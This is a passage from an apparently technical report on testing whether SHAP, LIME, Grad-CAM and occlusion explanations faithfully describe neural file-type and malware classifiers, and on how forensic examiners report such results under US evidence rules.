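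To check these rankings, de Jonge replaced the highest-ranked sections of each group with zeros and ran the classifier again. Blanking out the top section reduced accuracy to 62.9% using SHAP's ranking and 77.0% using Grad-CAM's. Blanking out the top two reduced it to 38.6% using Grad-CAM's ranking, and blanking out the top three reduced it to below 50% for all three methods. Blanking out randomly chosen sections always reduced accuracy less. Replacing the sections with random noise gave similar results, so the drop doesn't depend on the choice of zeros. The correlation between a section's size and its score was never above 0.13, so the scores didn't simply reflect size.

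The rankings were less reliable at the bottom. Blanking out the two lowest-ranked sections left accuracy above 99.8% for every method. But blanking out the three that Grad-CAM ranked lowest cut accuracy to 64.3%, about 8 points below the result for random sections. SHAP did best, with accuracy still at 85.7% after its five lowest-ranked sections were blanked out. A low Grad-CAM score is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored a section.

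LIME performed worst of the three on the highest-ranked sections. It was also the slowest, taking 31 minutes for the whole test set, compared with 27 minutes for SHAP and 35 seconds for Grad-CAM. But De Jonge tried only one configuration of each method, and LIME and SHAP might do better with more altered copies of each image.

These tests show that the classifier depends on certain sections, but not that those sections reveal what the program does. A compiler, the software that turns source code into a program, usually generates .eh_frame automatically, so de Jonge suspects that the classifier partly identifies the compiler. An attacker could change or remove the section without changing how the malware behaves. File-type models similarly risk identifying the conversion program if all their training images come from one program.

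De Jonge tested rankings averaged over each group of programs, so the results support a claim like "this section matters for this malware family" but don't confirm the explanation of any single file.

### How small a region the scores can separate

Shrinking the images limits what these scores can locate. Suppose a program of 1,048,576 bytes fills an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Once the image is shrunk to 224 rows, each row covers about 4,700 bytes, so an eight-byte signature would make up less than 0.2% of the first row. Grad-CAM is coarser still, because the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 has only seven rows at this image size, each covering about 150,000 bytes.

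The results for ELF files show the effect. Two small sections, .init_array and .fini_array, have identical average scores under all three methods, as we would expect if they shared a row. Five of the ten sections that Grad-CAM ranks highest have the same SHAP score, 0.159.

The methods also agree less than their correlations suggest. Within each group of programs, their section rankings had average correlations between 0.91 and 0.95, but in the overall ELF ranking, only three of Grad-CAM's top ten sections are in SHAP's top ten. If de Jonge scored every section that a group lacked as zero, those shared zeros would have raised the correlations.

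Mitu (2026), in *Why Does Aggressive Resizing Preserve Malware Image Classification Performance?*, trained separate models on smaller and smaller images from what appears to be the same collection. Accuracy stayed above 99% down to 8 by 8 pixels. With one of the three resizing methods, each pixel is the value of a single byte from the file, so 64 bytes from fixed relative positions were enough to tell the 14 groups apart. This suggests that the groups differ in simple ways that may not hold for other collections.

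This doesn't prove that de Jonge's model used the same shortcut. Mitu's model for 224-pixel images did not work reliably on images that had been shrunk and enlarged again, so models of that size seem to use finer detail. Mitu also trained decision trees on a few sampled bytes. The influential bytes often came from executable code, which Grad-CAM and LIME had ranked low in de Jonge's PE files. Code often takes up much of a program, so some of those bytes could have come from code by chance, but different models may well use different parts of the same file.

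The studies of byte values can't help with a suspected forged header because the researchers removed the bytes a forger would change. De Jonge's method keeps those bytes but combines them with thousands of others. WindowSHAP on a byte-level classifier comes closest to what an examiner needs, if the windows are short and someone tests the scores. The table compares the five designs.

| Study | What receives a score | Can it identify a region? | Test of the explanation | What the design can support |
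|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SIFT* | Weights of 256 byte values | No | Accuracy after dropping low-scoring features, with no random comparison | Choosing features for a classifier |
| Jinad and colleagues | Counts of 256 byte values | No | None | Ideas about which byte values a model uses |
| McCain | Windows of a fragment | Yes, to within a window | Correction of a bias in the training data | Finding problems in training data; locating evidence in a fragment if further tests confirm it |
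| *XAI for Detecting Packer Signatures* | Bytes, matched to parts of a PE file | Yes | Causal tests | Claims that a part of a program affected the packer label |
| De Jonge | Image areas, matched to named sections | Yes, but only roughly | Blanking out sections, compared with random choices | Claims that a section matters for a group of programs |

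## Checking whether an explanation is true of the model

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model used. De Jonge tested this on malware images for averages over groups of programs, but an examiner with one disputed file needs to know whether the scores for that file are faithful. Those scores can be wrong even when the software works correctly and the highlighted bytes look sensible. Most tests for this need only a few thousand more runs of the classifier.

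### Files the model never saw

Most of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP test don't resemble any real file. One might have a genuine ZIP header, then 700 zero bytes, then half of an index. Sarpong and Commey describe a model's output on such inputs as extrapolation, and warn that an explanation can appear faithful just because the model behaves badly on them. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) similarly criticizes tests that delete or blur parts of an image.

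Zeros can also add evidence for another type. TAR archives pad each stored file with zeros, so a model may treat a long run of zeros as a sign of TAR. Suppose a model's raw outputs for an archive are 4 for ZIP and 0 for TAR, and one window of compressed data contributes to neither. Replacing that window with zeros leaves the ZIP output at 4 but raises the TAR output to 5, so the ZIP probability falls from 98% to 27%. Occlusion then gives the window a score of 0.71 for ZIP, although the window added nothing to the ZIP output.

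### Bytes that depend on one another

In a PNG, the length and checksum of each chunk depend on its data. If fill bytes replace only the data, the checksum no longer matches. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give a simpler example with three features, where the third is always the product of the first two. Changing one feature alone almost always produces a combination that never appeared in the model's training data. A small network is unlikely to have learned to compute checksums, so a wrong checksum may not matter much. A chunk name followed by the wrong kind of data could matter more.

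Replacing hidden bytes with values that fit the rest of the file avoids impossible combinations, but it requires a second model of how the parts of a file relate, and that model has to be checked too. It can also give a positive score to bytes the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier reads nothing before byte 16. Restoring a PNG signature makes the replacement bytes in the rest of the file more like a PNG, so the PNG score rises and the signature gets a positive score, even though the classifier never read it. To find out whether the classifier used the signature, it is better for an examiner to choose replacement bytes without regard to the rest of the file, even though some of the copies will be unlike real files.

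Repeated information causes another problem. Kumar and colleagues show that if two features always have the same value, Shapley values depend on whether the analyst counts them as one feature or two. Suppose a model gives a Word document a probability of 0.90 if it can read the body and at least one of the archive's two copies of the name word/document.xml, and 0.10 otherwise. For the same model and file, the body and the name each score 0.40 if the two copies count as one feature, but the body scores 0.53 and each copy 0.13 if they count as two.

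### Repeated runs and different methods

LIME and KernelSHAP usually test a random sample of altered copies, so two runs on the same file can give different scores. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured this noise on a random forest that predicts income from 12 facts about a person. Patel ran each method several times on the predictions for 120 people, changing only the seed, the number that determines which random copies the software makes. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP. Some of that gap may come from the settings, since each KernelSHAP explanation used about 60,000 model evaluations and each LIME explanation used 5,000.

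Patel then replaced exact ages with a few broad bands and checked whether the scores changed by more than their noise. KernelSHAP's score for age did in all six versions of the experiment, but LIME's did in only two. Patel used the same seeds before and after each change, which removes much of the noise, so the smaller effects on LIME may still be real. But someone who compared two ordinary LIME runs with different seeds could not have distinguished those effects from chance.

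LIME and SHAP can also disagree with each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers also compared six methods on several models. On a classifier of news articles, where each word was a feature, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs divided into regions, the rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90. This suggests LIME and SHAP will agree more about windows of bytes than about single bytes, though the study did not test files.

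Agreement between LIME and SHAP is weaker evidence than it seems, because they usually use the same fill. In the TAR example, both would credit a window that contains no evidence for ZIP. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, which means developers can adjust the level of agreement. Someone can also design a model to produce misleading LIME and SHAP output.

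### Plausible regions

People tend to accept explanations that match what they expect. Kumar and colleagues cite a field study in which managers immediately judged a model useful because its most important features matched their intuitions. An examiner may accept a highlighted PNG signature for the same reason.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that an explanation can look plausible without reflecting what the model learned. They made pictures explaining image classifiers before and after replacing the learned weights with random numbers. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture both times. The pictures from integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the change, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals. Some pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that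 marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model.

The same could happen with bytes. Integrated gradients multiplies a model's sensitivity to each input by the difference between that input and a baseline value. If the baseline is zero, every zero byte in the file scores 0, so headers and text stand out against blank space whatever the model has learned.

An implausible explanation can also be true. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) applied integrated gradients to two classifiers that read raw bytes, using 210 malicious and 210 harmless Windows programs. They squared the scores so that positive and negative ones wouldn't cancel. In harmless programs, unused space between sections accounted for 26% of the total for one classifier and 41% for the other. A classifier can learn to use this space even though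 it has no function, so a malware expert might be wrong to dismiss the result. Perasso and colleagues didn't change those bytes to check whether the classifiers relied on them.

### What the theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on what some scores can reveal. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the total change in output from the fill to the real input. Linear means that if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements. The theorem doesn't cover LIME. It has three conditions:

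- The feature can vary continuously around its present value. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few possible values.
- The fill sometimes takes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

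Suppose a user wants to know whether small changes to a feature affect the output. Under these conditions, models exist that have the same score for the feature but opposite answers to that question. Any test that uses only the scores therefore has

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the share of cases in which the test detects a real effect, and specificity the share in which it correctly finds none, both for the least favourable model. A test with a sensitivity of 90% has a specificity of at most 10%, which is no better than guessing.

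For a file, this means that a byte's SHAP score doesn't predict what would happen if the byte had some other value. If the last byte of a PNG signature, 0A, scores 0.20 compared with a fill of zeros, changing it to 0B might leave the model's output the same or make the model reject the signature completely. The theorem doesn't directly cover windows that are only present or absent, but the earlier ZIP header and trailer example shows a similar problem, because removing the header had a different effect on each of three models even though its Shapley value was the same in all of them.

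A worst-case theorem might matter little in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The researchers recommend defining the question precisely and querying the model directly. This can be easy with bytes. Trying every other value of each of the first 16 bytes, one byte at a time, takes 4,080 runs, or about five seconds at Magika's speed.

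Shapley values can also misrepresent which features are relevant. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the answer. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value and a relevant one a value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

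The objection is less damaging for a forged header. Suppose a program answers ZIP unless the file has a PNG header and no ZIP trailer. For a file with both, the trailer alone guarantees the answer, so the header is irrelevant by this definition. But the header's Shapley value is −0.125 if each feature is treated as equally likely to be present or absent when the calculation leaves it out. That negative score is useful to an examiner because it shows that the header would count against ZIP in a file without the trailer. It would be misleading only if somebody read it as proof that the header affected this answer.

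In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of all the features can be both faithful to the model and stable under retraining. They checked the proof by computer and, in a survey of 77 public datasets, found unstable rankings in 68%. The start and end signatures of ZIP archives, for example, nearly always occur together, so one trained copy of a classifier might rely mainly on the first and another on the second.

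Averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied. Averaging would be a mistake in a disputed identification, because only one of those models labelled the file. An explanation of that model can still be accurate, but it isn't evidence about which features the next version of the classifier will use.

### Tests in order

The examiner should first repeat the explanation with new seeds, perhaps ten times, and report the range. If a header's score for ZIP varies from −0.12 to −0.06, its sign is reliable. If it varies from −0.05 to 0.04, the examiner can't say whether the header helped or hurt. Using four times as many altered copies roughly halves the noise. An exact Shapley calculation with a fixed fill has no seed, so this test is unnecessary.

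The next step is to repeat the test with different fills. A region that scores highly with zeros, random bytes and bytes from other files is a more reliable finding than one that scores highly only with zeros. For a suspected forged header, the most useful fill is the header the file should have had, because the comparison is then between two files that could both exist. For holiday.png, the disguised archive from earlier, the examiner can rebuild that header from the archive's index.

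*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) gives some theoretical support for this choice. For integrated gradients on models whose gradients change smoothly, the upper bound on a fill's error is lower when the fill is closer to the ideal comparison. In a particular case, a closer fill could still have a larger actual error than a more distant one.

The examiner should change the size and alignment of the windows. With the 2024 version of Magika, moving the boundaries by a multiple of four bytes keeps its chunks whole. The scores won't match exactly, but the same stretch of the file should still stand out. If a 64-byte window scores 0.30 and its two halves score 0.28 and 0.02, the evidence is probably in the first half. If both halves score about 0, the examiner shouldn't rely on the original score.

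The fourth test, from Adebayo and colleagues, is to replace the model's weights with random numbers and explain the same file again. The new scores should look quite different. Passing is weak evidence for LIME, SHAP or occlusion, because methods that remove parts of the input pass reliably, according to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023). *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the data, and that guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. The test is still worth running to catch mistakes in the set-up, such as explaining saved outputs from another file.

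The fifth test compares the effect of occluding the highest-scoring windows with that of occluding randomly chosen ones. Both sets should contain the same number of windows, so that an explanation can't pass simply by marking most of the file. Tests of this kind can still be fooled. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong explanation that scored better than leading methods on existing measures of faithfulness.

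The last test is to plant evidence whose effect the examiner has already measured. Suppose that writing the 16 bytes that begin every PNG over the start of 100 known ZIP archives raises their average PNG score from 0.01 to 0.60, while random bytes raise it only to 0.02. An explanation of the PNG score should rank the first window highest in archives where the planted bytes had a large effect, and give it a score near 0 in archives where they had none. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses a similar idea with images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label.

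Planting bytes tests the explanation method on files where the correct explanation is known, so it gives weaker evidence about the disputed file. The examiner can make the test more relevant by also planting the bytes in copies of the disputed file.

### An occlusion test with 24 windows

Suppose a classifier gives an archive a ZIP probability of 0.93, and SHAP scores its 24 windows. Replacing the three highest-scoring windows with fill lowers the probability by 0.55, to 0.38. The examiner then replaces 100 randomly chosen sets of three windows, and two of them lower the probability by at least as much. The p-value is

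(2 + 1) / (100 + 1) ≈ 0.03

The formula adds 1 to both numbers to include the original three windows, which also prevents a p-value of exactly 0. If SHAP's ranking were unrelated to how much the windows matter, a result this extreme would occur about 3% of the time.

This is good evidence that SHAP identified windows with an unusually large joint effect, at least with this fill. It doesn't show that all three matter, because if only two did, any of the 22 three-window sets containing that pair would do about as well. The examiner can check this by occluding the three windows one at a time and in pairs. The test also doesn't show that the other 21 windows are unimportant, since some may duplicate evidence the model used elsewhere.

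If the occlusion test uses the same fill as SHAP, any problem with that fill affects both. For example, if zeros make an archive resemble a TAR, SHAP will give high scores to the windows where zeros change the model's output most, and occluding those windows with zeros will confirm the scores. Using random bytes or real file data for the occlusion test makes it more independent of the SHAP scores. The examiner should also choose the fill and the number of windows in advance, because even with a useless ranking, five independent attempts have about a 14% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or less.

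The 24 windows form only 2,024 sets of three, and Magika could test them all in under three seconds, so random sampling isn't necessary. But if the top three windows are adjacent, as they might be in a header, it is fairer to compare them with other adjacent sets. The windows come from three separate parts of the file, so there are only 18 adjacent sets, and the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 18, or about 0.06.

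A model can use the highlighted windows and still be wrong, so these checks don't establish that the file is a ZIP archive. The p-value is not the probability that the explanation is false.

Different tests of faithfulness check different claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, a model might give an archive a score of 0.90 if either its header or its trailer is present, and an explanation might highlight only the header. Sufficiency, one of the three measures, keeps only the highlighted region. The score stays at 0.90, so the explanation is rated perfect. Comprehensiveness, another of the three, removes the highlighted region. The score again stays at 0.90, because the trailer is still there, so the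 same explanation gets the worst rating possible for this model.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that evaluators must justify their choice of test by the explanation's claim and intended use. An examiner who writes that the header was enough for the ZIP label should test whether the model still gives that label from the header alone, while one who writes that the label depended on the header should remove the header and see whether the label changes.

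### Simpler and more direct methods

| Method | What it needs | Cost for 24 windows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct occlusion | Only the model's scores | 25 runs, or 301 with every pair | Single windows can hide duplicated evidence |
| Integrated gradients | The model's weights | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Passes through inputs that no file can produce |
| Tracing pooled features | The weights and a suitable design | One run | Shows which chunks won, but not the effect of removing them |

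Direct occlusion is the best starting point for most disputes about a header. Each result is a plain statement about the model, such as "replacing these 64 bytes with zeros lowered the ZIP score by 0.20". Testing every pair of windows as well takes less than half a second with Magika and reveals cases where either of two windows is enough to keep the score high. For holiday.png, the examiner can measure the forgery's effect without LIME or SHAP by restoring the original header and recording how the ZIP and PNG scores change.

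Integrated gradients moves gradually from the fill to the real input and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way. For an input x and a fill x′, the score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where α goes from 0 at the fill to 1 at the input. Byte values have no meaningful halfway points, so the calculation uses the vectors that the model assigns to them. A point halfway between the vectors for 00 and 50 usually matches no byte at all. The method therefore relies on inputs even stranger than those of LIME and SHAP. It has no random seed, though, and it can score every byte without testing thousands of combinations.

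How much each region appears to matter depends partly on how those byte scores are added up. Demetrio and colleagues added the scores within each part of a program and found that the main file headers outweighed the other sections in MalConv, the malware classifier described earlier. Perasso and colleagues used squared scores and found that about half of MalConv's total came from the section containing code. The results are compatible because Perasso and colleagues did not measure the main headers separately. But the two methods can give the same region different totals, since scores of 0.30 and −0.30 add up to 0, while their squares add up to 0.18. A large section can also get a large total because it has more bytes.

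Some networks allow a more direct check. The 2024 version of Magika reads 1,536 bytes as 384 four-byte chunks, and an examiner can record in a single run which chunk supplied the maximum for each of the 256 pooled values. Apart from exact ties, at most 256 chunks can supply a maximum, so at least 512 of the bytes supply none of the values in the final calculation. The examiner can then check whether the forged signature is in any of the chunks that supplied a maximum.

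The final layer multiplies the 256 values by weights, so the examiner can calculate how much each value contributes to the difference between the raw ZIP and PNG outputs. If a chunk has the highest value, 2.0, and the weight for ZIP is 0.6 higher than the weight for PNG, the chunk adds 1.2 to ZIP's lead. But if the next-highest chunk has a value of 1.9, removing the first chunk lowers ZIP's lead by only 0.06. Recording the second-highest chunk as well therefore reveals duplicated evidence that a list of the highest chunks would miss. Normalization inside the network might let other chunks affect the highest values, so the examiner should confirm important results by changing the bytes and running the model again.

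Tracing becomes less precise in other designs. In the current version of Magika, each value comes from 20 bytes. *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (2019) studies the internal values of a deeper network, where each value can depend on a much longer stretch of bytes because of repeated convolution and pooling. MimeLens mixes information from the whole window before averaging it, so its output can't be traced back to a few chunks.

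## Deciding and reporting when the checks disagree

An explanation can pass all these tests and still describe only the model. To reach a finding about the file, an examiner has to combine the explanation with the other checks, and can't just take the majority result. Suppose a ZIP archive is named holiday.png and has a PNG header that misleads the classifier. Three of the four checks then give PNG, but a successful decode outweighs all three. The extension and signature count as one piece of evidence, and a classifier that reads the signature isn't fully independent of them.

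### A decision table

| Extension | Signature | Structure | Classifier | Next step | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | PNG | Decodes as PNG with no bytes left over | PNG | Run parsers for other plausible types | A valid PNG image |
| DOCX | ZIP | ZIP containing word/document.xml | ZIP or DOCX | Open the document | A Word document, which is also a ZIP archive |
| PNG | ZIP | Opens as ZIP | ZIP | Unpack it and trace where the name came from | A ZIP archive with the wrong extension |
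| PNG | PNG | Fails as PNG; ZIP apart from the header | ZIP | Unpack a copy and compare the header with the index | A ZIP archive with a replaced header |
| PNG | PNG | Fails as PNG; ZIP apart from the header | PNG | The same, and record the classifier's error | A ZIP archive with a replaced header |
| PNG | PNG | Valid as both PNG and ZIP | Either | Extract both contents | A file that is valid as both types |
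| PNG | PNG | Many good PNG chunks, then an error | PNG | Recover what still decodes | A damaged PNG image |
| PNG | PNG | Fails as every type tried | ZIP | Test the classifier on files altered in the same way | Unknown; the classifier suggests ZIP, with a stated error rate |
| GIF | None | Parses as PHP, which proves little | PHP | Read the text | Text containing PHP code |
| None | None | Too little data to parse | JPEG, above its threshold | Try to reassemble the file | A block that resembles JPEG data, with a stated error rate |
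| Any | None | Fails as every type tried | Generic label, or below the threshold | Measure entropy; look for a key or related files | Unknown, possibly compressed or encrypted |

The two rows with a replaced header lead to the same conclusion, although the classifier is right in one and wrong in the other. Once the archive opens, the classifier's answer no longer affects the finding. It matters much more when every parser fails, but even then the examiner should not report "the classifier suggests ZIP" as "the file is a ZIP archive".

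"Unknown" is a valid finding if the examiner says which types the parsers ruled out and what further evidence might identify the type, such as a password or the missing half of a download.

None of these conclusions establishes intent. Evidence of intent usually comes from elsewhere, such as a program on the same computer that writes PNG headers over archives, or a message explaining how to restore the archives. Fifty archives altered in the same way would suggest a routine, but wouldn't identify who was responsible for it.

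### The disguised archive

Before opening holiday.png, the examiner computes its SHA-256 hash, makes a working copy, and checks that the copy has the same hash. The examiner then keeps the original in write-protected storage and works only on copies, so anyone who doubts a result can start again from the same 20,598 bytes.

Suppose the forger overwrote all 16 opening bytes, so that the extension and libmagic both indicate PNG. The classifier gives ZIP a score of 0.91, above its threshold of 0.80. That score is a reason to try the ZIP parser early, though the examiner should run it whatever the score.

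As in the earlier checks, the PNG parser fails and the ZIP parser recovers the stored file intact, so the examiner can read report.txt.

To make the result easier to demonstrate, the examiner can also rebuild all 16 missing bytes from the archive's index and write them into a second working copy. An ordinary unpacking program should then open that copy. Its hash is different, so the examiner records the new hash too and lists every byte changed. Otherwise, an opponent could fairly ask whether the archive existed before the examiner made it.

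The finding might read:

> The file holiday.png is a ZIP archive containing one text file, report.txt. Its first 16 bytes match the start of a PNG image and contradict the archive's index. A person or program replaced those bytes after the archive was made, but the examination did not establish who or what did so, or why.

"Replaced" is a better word here than "forged", which implies a purpose. The finding also leaves out the classifier, because the finding would stand even if a court excluded the classifier's output.

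### A block with nothing to open

A 4,096-byte block from the middle of a disk may offer no such confirmation. If a classifier labels the block JPEG, the classifier's measured error rate has to support that label.

Precision is the useful figure, but studies often leave readers to calculate it. Tazi and colleagues' model had a recall of 91% and an F1 score of 0.78 on JPEG, which implies a precision of about 68%, so nearly a third of its JPEG labels were wrong. That share would be different on a disk with a different proportion of JPEG data.

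An examiner using that model could write that the block resembles JPEG data, and that in a test on files from US government websites about 68% of the blocks with this label came from JPEG files. Saying that the block is part of a photograph would overstate the result. The examiner also couldn't say whether the file type was disguised, because the block has no metadata to contradict. If the examiner later finds the neighbouring blocks and the whole image decodes, the report can say that the block is part of a photograph, and the model's error rate hardly matters.

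### What the report must contain

Another examiner should be able to repeat the work from the report and the original file. For a classifier's result, the report therefore needs more detail than a tool's name and a percentage.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| The file | Size, source, and SHA-256 hash of the original and each working copy; every byte changed in a copy |
| Tool and model | Version of each, output mode, and a hash of the model file |
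| Input bytes | The positions the model read, after any stripping of whitespace or padding |
| Score and threshold | The model's label, its score and threshold, the tool's final answer, and the next-highest types |
| Error rate | Results on comparable altered files: how many, how they were altered, how many got the right label and how many got the false one |
| Explanation settings | The output explained, method, windows, fill, number of runs, seeds and software version |
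| Tests of the explanation | The range across seeds, fills and window sizes, and the effect of occluding the top windows |
| Alternatives | Each type considered, where its parser stopped, and whether damage or a second valid format could explain the result |

The error rate will usually take the most work, because the examiner will probably have to measure it. One way is to write PNG headers over 300 known ZIP archives and run the same version of the model on them. If the model labels 276 of them ZIP and 21 PNG, its accuracy on this disguise is 92%, with a 95% interval of about 88% to 95%. If nobody has run such a test, the report should say that the error rate is unknown, and not substitute the 99% accuracy measured on ordinary files.

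The explanation needs careful wording too. Suppose the SHAP scores from the earlier three-window example used random bytes as the fill. This sentence is sound:

> Compared with random bytes, the header of holiday.png lowered the model's ZIP probability by about 8 percentage points on average across all combinations of header, body and trailer.

This one isn't:

> SHAP analysis confirmed that holiday.png is a disguised ZIP archive.

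It uses a description of the model as proof both of the file's type and that someone meant to hide it. The file is a ZIP archive, but the evidence for that is the decompressed text and its checksum.

### Rule 702 and Daubert

In US federal courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony. The witness must be qualified, and the testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. The party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that a 2023 amendment added this standard to the rule's text because many courts had been leaving the requirements for the jury to weigh.

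In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested factors a judge might consider: whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. A method doesn't have to satisfy every factor.

A parser does well on these questions because the format's specification is public and a second program can check the result. A neural classifier has a more mixed record. Magika's large published test didn't cover forged headers. Its use in Gmail shows that engineers accept it for routing attachments, which is a different job from supporting a disputed identification in court.

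Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify that a digital copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes. Rule 902(13) allows a similar certification for records that a machine produces. But as Furman notes, such a certificate covers authenticity and doesn't assure reliability. It can establish that a classifier printed "ZIP", but not that the classification is reliable.

In a criminal trial, who ran the tools may also matter. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court limited an expert's use of an absent analyst's statements to support a drug identification. Furman reports that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on an absent analyst's report without disclosing it to the jury, and that most seem to say no. A prosecutor would be safer calling the examiner who ran the tools.

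England and Wales put more of the burden on the laboratory before a case begins. The Forensic Science Regulator's Code of Practice, in force since October 2023, requires forensic providers to validate a method against written requirements for its intended use. A court may consider a failure to follow the code, but that failure doesn't automatically exclude the evidence. A laboratory would have a hard time justifying the use of a classifier on files with forged headers if it had tested the classifier only on ordinary files.

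### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on an AI tool, but less clearly when an officer with no knowledge of the tool runs it and reads the answer to the jury. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to that answer. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the proposal would extend to forensic analysis.

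The rule is not in force. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek public comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the comment period ended in February 2026. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Another objection, from testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), was that judges would have to translate language written for human experts into terms that fit models and algorithms.

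In May 2026, the committee declined to send the rule forward and redrafted it. The new text refers to "artificial intelligence" and would require advance notice and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. Its definition of AI includes machine-based systems that make predictions or decisions for human-defined objectives. A lawyer could argue that this covers even libmagic, whose rules involve no training.

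The redraft would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee met again in Boston on 15 October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

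Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes closing the gap another way, by having courts treat an AI system's statements as hearsay, which witnesses generally can't repeat unless an exception applies (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin agrees that the present rules already require experts to show their AI tools are reliable, so the outcome of this debate would change little for an examiner who testifies about a classifier.

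The committee is also drafting Rule 901(c), on items fabricated with generative AI. Overwriting 16 bytes doesn't involve generative AI, so a forged header alone wouldn't bring a file under the rule. But Brinsa writes that the committee's reporter proposed listing anomalous metadata among the facts that could support a claim of fabrication. An examiner may therefore have to explain that a photograph with the wrong extension can still be genuine.

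### Explanations as evidence

McCain argues that if nobody can interpret a classifier's decisions, it is fair to question whether its output is trustworthy enough for collecting criminal evidence, and that explanations can make the model more valid and transparent. Explanations also give the opposing side something specific to challenge. For example, if an explanation shows that a PNG label came mostly from the first 16 bytes, the opponent can ask what happens when those bytes change.

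The other position is that a court needs to know how often the method is wrong, which a coloured plot of bytes doesn't show. The plot can make a weak result look well reasoned, especially if it highlights a signature that the jury has just learned to recognise. Earlier tests partly support this worry, since an explanation can look sensible when it doesn't reflect what the model learned.

Under the draft note to Rule 707, a judge should consider whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works, and a process nobody can explain should fail in most cases. But an expert can overcome this problem by describing how the machine was trained and showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Although the note is not final, its concerns closely follow Rule 702's, so a judge could reasonably ask an expert the same things now.

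A lawyer could argue either way about whether a file classifier counts as a process nobody can explain. An examiner can trace the calculations in the 2024 version of Magika, but it is much harder to say why training produced those particular weights. This uncertainty is another reason to have a validation study ready.

Validation deserves more weight than an explanation when the question is whether the label is right, because it measures how often the model mislabels similar files, which a SHAP score doesn't. But an error rate is an average, and an explanation can help show that the disputed file is unlike the files tested. If the model was 99% accurate on files with genuine headers, and its label for this file depended on a replaced header, the 99% no longer applies.

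Explanations are therefore more useful for challenging a label than for supporting one. An opponent can often mount a stronger challenge by changing the suspicious bytes and rerunning the model, which requires a copy of the file and access to the exact model. The draft note raises the question of such access, including whether the developer offers usable research licences. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* raises the related question of whether AI evidence that a judge has admitted can be meaningfully tested at trial with no expert to cross-examine. The examiner who made a SHAP plot should therefore be there to answer questions about the fill, the windows and the tests the plot failed.
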